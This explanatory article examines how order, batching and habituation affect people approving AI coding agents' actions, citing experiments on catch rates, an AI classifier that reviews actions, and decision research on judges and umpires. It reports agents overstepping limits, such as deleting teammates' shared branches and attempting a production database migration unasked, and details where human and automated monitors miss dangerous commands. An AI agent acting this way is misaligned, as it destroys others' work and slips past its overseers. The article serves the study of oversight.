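# Order and Batching Effects in Human Approval of AI Agents' Actions

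## What does a person approving an AI agent's actions see, and how could order matter?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running a command, editing a file, opening a web page or sending a message, then reads the result and picks the next step. Some actions can do damage, so many agents pause before taking them and ask a person to allow or refuse. This request is called an approval prompt. A review queue is all the requests waiting for a person's decision, and a batch is a set of those requests that the person sees together or gets through in one sitting.

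An order effect is a change in a person's decision about an item caused by its position in a sequence or by the items before it. If a developer rejects a command when it appears first but approves the same command when it appears fortieth, that may well be an order effect. Judges, loan officers, radiologists, inspectors and examiners also decide one case after another, and researchers know far more about order effects in their work than in the approval of AI agents' actions, where there are still few direct measurements.

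### One short session

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and types: fix the failing date test and clean up the old branches. (A branch is a separate line of work inside a project's version history, and old ones pile up.) The agent begins by searching and reading files, which needs no permission. Then it wants to do six things that do need permission, at least in what Anthropic calls Manual mode, where Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network:

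1. edit the file that handles dates
2. run the tests with `npm test`
3. install a missing package
4. run `npm test` again
5. commit the fix, that is, record it in the project's history
6. delete eleven branches from the server that the whole team shares

Five of these are routine, but in the branch deletion the agent is about to remove other people's work, when the developer meant only the stale branches on one laptop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent listed the remote ones, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In another incident from the log, an agent tried to migrate a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness. They are hard to catch because each action looks like a reasonable next step towards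 something the user asked for.

### Four forms of approval

In the simplest form, the developer sees a prompt for each command. For the test run, the example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and a question asking whether to proceed. The developer can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands of that kind, or refuse. Some prompts also include an option to switch to a mode with fewer questions. If the developer refuses with a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working. In the main conversation, refusing without a comment stops the agent.

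The prompt doesn't show what the command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, reviewed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found 31 in which an uninformative prompt was part of the cause. One of their examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. So the reviewer often has little evidence to judge by, regardless of the order in which requests appear.

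Approving a whole plan moves the decision earlier. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project without editing the source code, then writes a plan. The developer can accept the plan and let the agent proceed, accept it but still approve each edit by hand, or send it back. People seem to treat plans differently from single commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests. How much a plan helps depends on its wording. If it says "Delete merged branches, local and remote", the developer can see what would be deleted and object, but a developer who accepts "Clean up branches" may be approving a deletion that nobody has looked at.

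If the developer picks "don't ask again" at the test run, Claude Code saves a standing rule that lets later test runs go ahead without a prompt, both in this session and in future sessions on the same project. A rule saved this way covers only what the prompt named. Rules that people write by hand can be much wider. For example, `git log *` allows commands that show a project's history, while `git *` allows every command in the version-control program, including those that delete shared branches. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and some of these rules allowed any command.

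Finally, a person can review the finished code. Claude Code has a mode that allows edits inside the project without approval, so the developer can read them afterwards as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of old and new. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, advises users to treat the agent's suggestions like any other pull request, meaning a set of changes that someone checks before they are added to the main code. In the session above, the diff would show the corrected date handling and the new package but not the branch deletion, which doesn't change the code.

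Reviewing code carefully does not seem to make developers careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures are self-reported and, if anything, probably understate how often developers approve actions without close review. Developers who inspected diffs were a partial exception, as they less often approved four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

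People now make fewer of these decisions. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. People still answer prompts if they choose Manual mode, if they have written a rule that forces a question, or if the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and by default asks the user when it needs to edit files outside the project or use the network. Under that policy, the date fix and both test runs would not need a prompt, but the package installation and the branch deletion would. The dangerous action would therefore come much earlier in the developer's queue, even though the agent had done the same work.

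### Four ways order or grouping could act

Take the branch deletion, sixth in the queue, and suppose the developer approves it. What about its place might have contributed?

Earlier decisions might affect the next one. A developer who has just approved a commit may approve the next action more readily. Or, after five approvals in a row, the developer may feel that a refusal is due. In both cases, the effect would come from the earlier decisions rather than the time of day or the length of the session.

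An order effect that depends on how many items the reviewer has already handled is a position effect. It would show up even if every earlier verdict had been reversed. The reviewer might be tired, or might have seen the same approval box so often that they no longer notice it. Six prompts are hardly enough to cause either, but Zhong and colleagues note that a session can include hundreds of rounds of action and result, and a developer may have several sessions in a day.

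The content of the neighbouring items could also shift the judgement. A mass deletion may look more alarming after two harmless test runs than it would alone, an effect psychologists call contrast. The same deletion may instead pass as routine housekeeping if it appears between a commit and another tidy-looking git command, which is called assimilation.

Finally, the number of actions that one answer covers could also matter. If the agent listed all six actions and asked for a single yes or no, the deletion would be one line in six, and refusing it would mean refusing five useful actions as well. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and show it as a whole, because they argue that people judge related actions better together. However, 55% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues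 said they found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

In an ordinary session, the first three of these influences occur together. By the time the deletion comes up, the developer has approved the item before it, has handled five items, and has been looking at harmless ones. We can't tell from a log of that session which of the three mattered. Reviewers might also respond differently to late actions because the actions themselves differ, since agents tend to edit first and commit or push at the end. To isolate one influence, an experimenter has to vary it while holding the others constant, for instance by showing the same deletion second to some reviewers and sixth to others, with the same command just before it each time.

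Some order effects are justified. A developer who has just watched the tests fail has good reason to refuse a commit that would otherwise have been fine. Mitchell and colleagues include keeping track of the agent's plan and earlier actions in an approver's job, and someone who does that will sometimes rightly give the same command different answers at different points. An order effect is a problem when the decision changes even though the earlier items carried no information about the action.

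### Why the approval rate says so little

A reviewer can make two kinds of error, so measuring a reviewer's performance takes two rates. The catch rate is the share of items the reviewer rejects among those that should be rejected. The false rejection rate is the share the reviewer rejects among those that are acceptable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) allows for both kinds of error in its account of effective oversight, which in its most demanding form reduces the risks introduced by human intervention as well as those from the AI. A third measure, prevalence, is the share of items in the queue that should be rejected.

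Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, explains the two rates by two separate properties of the reviewer, sensitivity and the decision threshold. It assumes that every action gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a problem. Dangerous actions give more on average than safe ones, but the amount varies within each kind, and the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. In the textbook version, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses for people working with automated aids, the curves have equal spread, and a d′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell the two kinds apart. The decision threshold is how much evidence the reviewer needs before rejecting an action. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), whose overseers are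 AI models, describes d′ as how far apart flawed and sound work look, and the threshold as where the overseer draws the line between them.

The formula, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives it for people checking AI-assisted work, comes to this in the present terms:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.05) is about −1.64.

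Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, a prevalence of 1%. A reviewer who catches 60% of the dangerous actions and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. Later in the day, the reviewer's catch rate drops to 40%, which can happen in two different ways.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions wrongly rejected | Approval rate | d′ |
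|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (60% and 5%) | 6 | 4 | about 50 | 94.4% | 1.9 |
| Stricter demand for evidence (40% and 1.6%) | 4 | 6 | about 16 | 98.0% | 1.9 |
| Loss of discrimination (40% and 5%) | 4 | 6 | about 50 | 94.6% | 1.4 |

A reviewer who demands stronger evidence before refusing can still tell dangerous actions from safe ones as well as before, but has moved the line for refusal from 1.64 standard deviations above the average safe action to about 2.15. Two more dangerous actions get through, and about 34 fewer safe ones are needlessly refused. If the reviewer instead gets worse at telling them apart, the line stays at 1.64 but dangerous actions look more like safe ones. This also lets two more dangerous actions through, without reducing the number of safe ones refused.

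The reviewer who has really got worse approves 94.6% of actions, up from 94.4% at the start, a difference too small to notice on a dashboard. You can't tell excellent work from useless work by the approval rate alone. A perfect reviewer of this queue approves 99% of actions, but so does one who rejects ten harmless commands and approves all ten dangerous ones. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic reads as a sign of reflexive clicking. That may be right, but if 1% of prompts were dangerous, flawless reviewers would approve even more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review time that falls while the approval rate holds steady, which is at least a hint that people have stopped reading.

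Overall accuracy is no better as a measure. In this example, someone who approves every action without reading it is right 99% of the time, and the stricter reviewer scores higher than the starting one despite missing more of the actions that should be rejected. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for looking beyond such totals to the reviewer's decision threshold.

Approval rates are also hard to compare because they depend on the share of dangerous actions among those reviewed. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 10 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. If standing rules let 900 of the safe actions through without a prompt, the same reviewer sees only 100 actions, including the 10 dangerous ones, and approves 90%.

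Requiring more evidence before refusing an action isn't necessarily a fault, either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a rule for setting the best threshold, based on how rare the errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. For this queue, the starting reviewer's threshold is best if about 26 times as much is at stake in a dangerous action as in a safe one. The threshold of the reviewer who requires more evidence is best if the ratio is about 10. If a wrong approval loses a colleague's work and a needless refusal takes up a minute, the true ratio is probably higher than 26, which would make both reviewers too lenient.

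A drop from six catches to four, in one person over a thousand prompts, could easily be luck, because ten dangerous actions are very few. A reviewer whose true catch rate stays at 60% would still catch four or fewer of the ten about one time in six.

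## Do people catch fewer dangerous actions as a session of approvals goes on?

People probably do catch fewer dangerous actions as a session goes on, but the most direct experiment isn't enough to establish this on its own, because it compared some people early in a session with different people late in one. Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, in the article announcing auto mode as Claude Code's default.

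### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

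Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% Wilson confidence interval, 11.6% to 15.8%). The interval accounts only for chance in which testers the vendor recruited, not for any difference in how developers behave on their own projects.

Auto mode's classifier, an AI model, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six more, which testers refused and the classifier allowed. By subtraction, testers and the classifier both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

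The planted commands were meant to be obvious, and the classifier does somewhat worse on subtler ones. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions taken from real sessions. It also conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, though the testers evidently weren't reviewing that carefully.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions got longer, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

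### Is the drop from 17% to 5% an order effect?

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If the experimenters chose the position at random, the two groups should be alike on average, and position would be the likely cause of the difference. Anthropic says only that the swap came "partway through each session", not how the experimenters chose the moment. Even with a random choice, the groups could differ if some sessions ended before the fiftieth prompt, because only people with long sessions could then be in the late group.

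Differences between testers could produce the published figures even if nobody got worse during the session. Suppose the swap came after a fixed number of minutes, so that the testers who had already answered 50 prompts by then were the fastest clickers. Suppose also that careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands and fast ones refuse 5%, however long they have been working. If the early group is four-fifths careful testers and one-fifth fast ones, it refuses 17%. If the late group consists entirely of fast testers, it refuses 5%.

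The size of the late group also matters, and Anthropic doesn't report it. If 100 testers saw the command after 50 or more prompts, about five refused it, and the 95% interval for their catch rate is roughly 2% to 11%, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the lower rate. If there were only 20, a single refusal would make 5%, and the interval would be about 1% to 24%, which includes the early rate. Given the overall rate of 13.6%, the late group can't have been much larger than 300 unless testers in the middle of their sessions did better than those at the start.

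The classifier's flat rate is some evidence against another possible explanation, that the commands planted late were harder to recognise. If they had been, the classifier would probably have missed more of them too. This isn't conclusive, because a command that is hard for a person to recognise may not be hard for a language model.

There is also no false rejection rate, so we can't tell whether late testers had stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones or had just become more reluctant to refuse. If early and late testers both refused 3% of safe prompts, their sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2. But if the rate fell from 3% among early testers to 0.5% among late testers, d′ would have stayed at about 0.9, and the whole drop in refusals of dangerous commands would come from a higher threshold for refusing. Anthropic or its vendor could presumably settle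 this from the answers to the other prompts.

The setting could have biased the catch rate in either direction. Testers who knew they were being evaluated may have been more careful than usual. But a destructive command in someone else's test environment doesn't threaten anything the tester cares about, so approving it may have seemed reasonable. Testers could also have become more willing to approve such commands during a session, as they saw that nothing they approved caused trouble.

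Anthropic has some evidence from real projects, but it doesn't address whether people catch fewer dangerous actions later in a session. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work.

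Anthropic was also arguing for its automated alternative when it published these results. That's no reason to think the counts are wrong, and an outside vendor recorded them. But Anthropic decided which results to report, and it left out the positions, the group sizes and the refusals of safe prompts, which are needed to interpret the decline.

Even taken at face value, the decline explains only a small part of the testers' poor performance. The early group already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, compared with 86% overall. Shorter sessions might therefore help slightly.

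### What everyday approval rates add

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. The rise could reflect widespread habituation, but it doesn't establish it.

The people answering prompts in August, and the prompts themselves, may have differed from those in March, though. Anthropic says that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Auto mode had also become available in the meantime. The users who were most tired of prompts may have stopped seeing them, which would tend to lower the approval rate. Wider use of standing rules would also tend to lower it, while better models would raise it by proposing fewer actions that deserve a refusal. The two published rates aren't enough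 to separate these influences.

They also average over every position in every session, so they can't show whether the fiftieth prompt gets less attention than the first. They do show that users in August could have stopped at most three dangerous actions per hundred prompts, even if every refusal was correct.

### Other studies of people approving agents' actions

Two other experiments from 2026 recorded the order in which people saw an agent's actions, but neither reports a catch rate by position.

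In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

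In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the next step, participants approved 55% of the unsafe actions.

| Experiment | People | Prompts per person | Share that ought to be rejected | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
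|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 50 or more for some | one planted command each | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 12 | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |

People caught far more in the two short experiments, where unsafe actions were common. This is only weak support for the idea that long runs of harmless prompts make people careless, because the studies differed in other ways. Participants in both experiments were assigned to supervise an agent, whereas Anthropic's testers were there to code. The actions also differed, which may matter because approval rates can vary widely by action. In Yan's experiment, 88% of those asked about every action approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

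Yan used two action orders, which kept overreaching actions from clustering at the end. But each action stayed within the same part of the day (morning, afternoon or evening), so even a breakdown by position couldn't compare the same action at the very start and very end.

In Yan's data, people who saw fewer prompts did not block more overreach. This goes against a simple habituation explanation, in which fewer interruptions would keep people alert. A second group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 because a model had already let eight harmless actions through. It blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that answered all 18. Perhaps the second group trusted the model's screening. There may also have been too little time for habituation to matter, since the participants who approved every action spent less than two and a half minutes in total on their decisions.

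Hossain and colleagues logged the order of trials and included it in their statistical model, but they don't report an estimate of its effect. They argue that habituation becomes the dominant risk when violations are rare, citing older work on consent dialogs and browser warnings. Their own results concern how much information participants had. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% with the ordinary prompt to 43% when participants could see the exact details of the action, and to 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log. The rate was 24% with an interface that linked the relevant earlier steps to the pending action, though this last improvement could be due to chance. An uninformative prompt is as much of a problem at the start of the day as after fifty other prompts. Lack of information can't be the main explanation for the results from Anthropic's testers, because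 the planted commands were obviously dangerous as written.

The best evidence that tracks the same people over time comes from code review, and it covers months rather than a single session. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents, for 11,429 reviews in all. They split each person's reviews into tenths in chronological order. From the first tenth to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

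Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that if reviewers had simply learned that the agents were reliable, they would have approved more but kept inspecting as closely, so they take the fall in comments as a sign of less effort. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to fix, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, even if reviewers inspected just as closely.

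In the same projects, approval of human pull requests fell over the period while approval of agents' work rose, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during 2025, and an improvement in their code would produce the same divergence. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but the two rise together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. We can't calculate a catch rate without known errors in the code, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if the code had improved.

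### How habituation works

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. In the standard account, the first encounter leaves a mental model of the thing. The brain compares later encounters with that model automatically, without any decision to stop paying attention, and the closer the match, the weaker the response. Unlike a tired person, who responds less to everything, a habituated person still responds to something that looks new.

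Computer security warnings are the closest well-studied analogue to approval prompts. Both interrupt people who are trying to do something else, and the quickest way past them is usually to click yes. In *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), Anderson, Vance and colleagues used functional MRI to measure people's brain activity as they saw repeated warnings within a single session. Activity in visual processing areas declined with repetition, but it declined less when the warning looked different each time.

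Many of the same researchers then followed 15 people over five consecutive days in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). Each day, participants lay in a scanner for about half an hour while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw 20 warnings that never changed and 20 that did, each four times a day, and rated how severe the content was. The changing warnings gained a symbol or a red background, jiggled, or zoomed in. Each day, participants also saw 20 new pictures of ordinary software. These served as a baseline because tiredness would weaken the response to them as well.

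Brain activity and eye movements both showed that people habituated to the warnings. With each repetition, people's eyes fixed on about 0.31 fewer points on an unchanging warning and about 0.20 fewer on a changing one. The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline over the week.

People who look less at a warning may still obey it, because they might recognise it at a glance and respond correctly. So Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment, which measured behaviour. They built an app store, told students it was unrelated to the research, and asked them to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. Four permissions were off limits, including permission to delete the user's photos and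 to charge purchases to a credit card, and students had to pass a quiz on the four before starting. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and about a third included a forbidden permission.

Vance and colleagues randomly assigned students to see warnings that always looked the same or kept changing. At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with unchanging warnings rejected 55% and the other group rejected 76%. These figures cover the 102 students who took part on at least half the days.

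Unlike Anthropic's experiment, this one followed the same people from start to finish and randomly varied the feature that was supposed to cause the habituation. The random assignment helps address the main rival explanation, the "crying wolf" effect. Students may have learned that the warnings didn't matter, because no one ever suffered for installing a risky app. Since that was equally true of both groups, it could explain the 11-point fall among students whose warnings changed, but not easily the extra 21 points among those whose warnings stayed the same. Vance and colleagues don't report how often students rejected safe apps, so here too the fall could partly reflect a higher decision threshold.

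In their statistical model, each additional unchanging warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7%. At that rate, fifty prompts would lower a catch rate of 17% to about 5%, the drop that Anthropic reported. The match is surely this close by luck, because the students' warnings were spread over weeks and Anthropic's positions are only approximate. Still, it suggests that ordinary habituation would be enough to produce a decline like the one among the testers.

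The two groups started at very different levels, however, with the students at 87% and the testers at about 17%. The students knew which four permissions to refuse and had been told to look for them, while no one had told the testers to watch for dangerous commands. Habituation from earlier use of similar prompts may also have lowered the testers' starting point, though nothing Anthropic has published can confirm that.

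After a day or more without warnings, the students' odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high as they would have been without the break, roughly undoing the effect of 29 warnings. The estimate is imprecise, and the experiment didn't test shorter breaks, such as a pause during a coding session.

Like the unchanging warnings, an approval prompt appears in the same box each time, even though the command inside it differs. People can miss a change of wording inside a familiar box. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways of drawing attention to the important part of a security dialog. In one measurement, people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. A 2014 follow-up compared four frequencies of exposure. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, showing the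 dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed the change to about a third.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) describes three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, in which people who had grown used to frequent, harmless notifications responded less to security warnings they had never seen before. This could happen even when people consciously distinguished the two. A developer who has approved forty test runs may therefore be habituated to the first deletion request they see, because it appears in the same kind of prompt. The effect was weaker when the warning looked different from the notifications or required a different kind of response. An agent could make the prompt for a mass deletion look unlike the prompt for a test run, or ask the user to type the name of what it is about to delete. Neither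 change would help if the software mistook a dangerous command for a routine one, because the user would see the ordinary prompt.

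## Does approving one case make people more likely to reject the next?

Asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires are slightly more likely to say no just after saying yes. Juries in eighteenth-century London and food-safety inspectors in the United States instead tended to repeat their previous decision. Users of coding agents approve almost everything, so a tendency to alternate can't change many of their decisions.

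Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for negative autocorrelation in three professions. Negative autocorrelation is a tendency to decide the opposite of the previous decision more often than the merits warrant. They coded each decision as 1 for a yes (granting asylum, approving a loan or calling a strike) and 0 for a no, then fitted this equation:

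decision = constant + β × previous decision + controls + error

A β of −0.03 means that, other things being equal, approval is 3 percentage points less likely after an approval than after a rejection. If cases come in random order and people judge each one on its merits, β should be zero. But if strong and weak cases happened to alternate, a fair judge's decisions would alternate too, so the evidence that one decision affects the next is only as strong as the evidence that the order was random.

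### Judges, loan officers and umpires

US immigration courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and each judge takes them in the order they came in. Strong claims may still arrive in clusters, for instance when a war breaks out, but that would make neighbouring cases more alike and push β up rather than down. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue also controlled for how often other judges in the same court had recently granted asylum. In slides from 2015, Chen and colleagues reported that the case after a grant looked very slightly stronger than the case after a denial, based on what the records show about the applicants, but this check can't cover parts of a case that weren't recorded.

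The 357 judges made 150,357 decisions between 1985 and 2013. After a grant, they were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant the next application, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The gap grew as Chen and colleagues narrowed the sample. It was 1.1 points without the judges who granted or denied nearly everything, and 1.6 points when the two decisions also fell on the same day. It was 3.3 points when both applicants had also come to court in the same way (both had applied on their own initiative, or both were fighting deportation). The 3.3-point gap implies that about 1.6% of decisions would have gone the other way without the bias. It is the best-known number from the asylum data, but it describes only 16% of the decisions.

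The loan data come from an experiment on pay that Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran with 188 loan officers from Indian banks. In each session, an officer approved or rejected six real applications, shown in random order, whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Under one pay scheme, officers earned 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. These officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application right after approving one. Under the two schemes that rewarded accuracy, the difference was close to zero.

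The order in the loan experiment wasn't quite random, because most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. A bad loan was more likely after a good one, so even a flawless officer would have been slightly more likely to reject a loan after approving one. This can't explain much of the result, since the officers weren't good at telling the loans apart, approving 78% of the good ones and 62% of the bad ones. Holding the true quality of the current loan constant only reduced the drop from 8.1 points to 7.1.

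Baseball offers far more data and a known right answer. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate defined by the rules, and a ball if it didn't. A tracking system recorded where each pitch went. Among 1.5 million calls from 2008 to 2012, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call was a strike. The comparison controls for pitch location, so the difference consists of mistakes. Pitchers also react to calls, but after a called strike they were slightly more likely to throw another true strike, which would make another strike call more likely.

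### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The clearest evidence comes from pay, because the experimenters assigned the pay schemes at random. The difference between schemes was largest among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of cases. When paid for every approval, these officers were 22.5 percentage points less likely to approve a case after an approval than after a rejection, compared with about 5 points when paid for accuracy. The 22.5-point estimate is based on only about 300 decisions, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 10 to 35 points. Higher stakes don't always reduce the effect, since umpires alternated slightly more at the moments that mattered most to the result of a game.

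People also alternate more when the evidence is unclear. A previous strike lowered the chance of another by 3.5 percentage points on pitches within an inch and a half of the edge of the strike zone, but by only 0.2 points on obvious pitches. Loan officers alternated less when they spent longer on a file. Based on the published estimates, an officer who looked at a file for one minute would be about 13 points less likely to approve it after approving the previous one, compared with about 2 points for an officer who took the average three and a half minutes. But the officers chose how long to spend, so this difference may partly reflect how careful the officers were or how easy the files were.

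Experience seems to reduce this effect. Asylum judges with less than eight years in the job were 4.8 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case, compared with 1.6 points for more experienced judges. The same judges also alternated less as their careers went on, so the difference isn't only due to the judges most prone to the effect leaving.

The effect was stronger when successive cases were similar. If two successive asylum applicants had the same nationality, granting asylum to the first lowered the second's chances by about 6 points, compared with 2 points if their nationalities differed. Time between decisions appears to weaken the effect, but the evidence is mixed. The asylum effect was larger within a day than across days, though that difference could be due to chance. For umpires, the effect was 1.5 points when one call immediately followed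 another, clearly more than the 0.9 points across all calls, which included some separated by a swing.

### How the statistics can mislead

A software company could run the same regression on its log of approval prompts, and the obvious ways of doing it give wrong answers.

Suppose two reviewers decide by tossing weighted coins, one approving 20% of items and the other 80%. If an analyst pools their decisions, an approval probably came from the lenient reviewer, who also made the next decision. The approval rate is therefore 68% after an approval and 32% after a rejection. This gives a β of +0.36, even though the previous decision has no effect on either reviewer. Differences between reviewers push β upwards, and they can be large. In New York's immigration court, two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10% of their cases during the same four years in which three others granted it in more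 than 80%.

The standard remedy is to compare each reviewer with their own average (fixed effects), but this biases β downwards. If a reviewer tosses a coin for each of 20 items and approves 10, the chance that the decision after an approval is also an approval is 9 in 19, because only 9 of the other 19 decisions are approvals. After a rejection, the chance is 10 in 19. The gap is −1/19, or about −5 percentage points, even though no decision affects the next. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, prove that the expected gap is −1/(n−1) for n decisions, whatever the approval rate. It is only −1 point with 100 decisions, but −20 points with the six files in a loan session.

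Chen and colleagues therefore avoided fixed effects in their main results. For judges, they controlled for the grant rate in the judge's other cases and for the number of grants among the last five decisions. For loan officers, they controlled for the approval rate in the officer's other sessions. Any differences between people that these controls missed would raise β, so its negative sign is probably not an artefact.

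Looking only at what follows a streak adds another downward bias. Suppose a reviewer tosses a fair coin to decide each of three prompts, and an analyst calculates the share of approvals among the decisions that follow an approval. In two of the eight possible sequences, no decision follows an approval. In the other six, the share is 0 in three cases, ½ in one and 1 in two, which averages 5/12, or 42%, instead of 50%. The average is too low because each sequence gets equal weight, however many decisions it contributes.

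This bias grows with the length of the streak. In 100 coin tosses, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is about 35%. Miller and Sanjurjo show that the bias distorted the results of a famous 1985 basketball study, which found that players did barely better after three hits than after three misses. Correcting for it raised the difference from 3 percentage points to 13. An analyst who averaged each reviewer's approval rate after a run of approvals could easily find alternation where there was none. A safer method is to shuffle each reviewer's decisions many times and check whether the real sequence alternates more than the shuffled ones. Pooling decisions across reviewers, as Chen and colleagues did, also shrinks the bias, provided the analyst accounts for differences between reviewers in some other way.

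### Why people might alternate

Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. This is the mistaken belief that a random event is less likely if it has just happened. Someone who has seen a coin land heads four times, for example, may feel that tails is due. In their model, a judge forms an expectation before looking at a case, as if cases were drawn from a small urn and not put back. If the urn starts with five good cases and five bad ones, the chance of a good case falls to 4/9 after one good draw and 3/8 after two. The judge then combines this expectation with the evidence. Strong evidence outweighs the expectation, which would explain why umpires hardly alternate on obvious pitches.

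A person might also alternate for other reasons. A judge may see an ordinary case as weak because the previous one was strong, which is called a contrast effect. A judge may have a quota of grants in mind, or may still be learning how strict to be. A judge who understands chance may avoid streaks so as not to look biased to people who don't. These explanations make different predictions about how the last two decisions affect the next one.

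| Explanation | After two yeses | After one yes and one no |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | Another yes is least likely | A yes is less likely if the latest decision was a yes |
| Contrast with the previous case only | Same as after any single recent yes | Only the latest case matters |
| Quota | Another yes is least likely | Order makes no difference |
| Learning how strict to be | Another yes is less likely | Order makes no difference, unless recent cases teach more |
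| Wish to seem fair to others | Same as the gambler's fallacy, if the others hold it | Same as the gambler's fallacy |

The next table gives the results, as percentage-point changes in the chance of a yes compared with the chance after two noes.

| Last two decisions, latest second | Asylum judges | Loan officers | Umpires, uninterrupted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | −5.5 | −7.5 | −2.1 |
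| No, yes | −3.7 | −3.2 | −1.9 |
| Yes, no | −0.8 | −6.9 | −0.7 |

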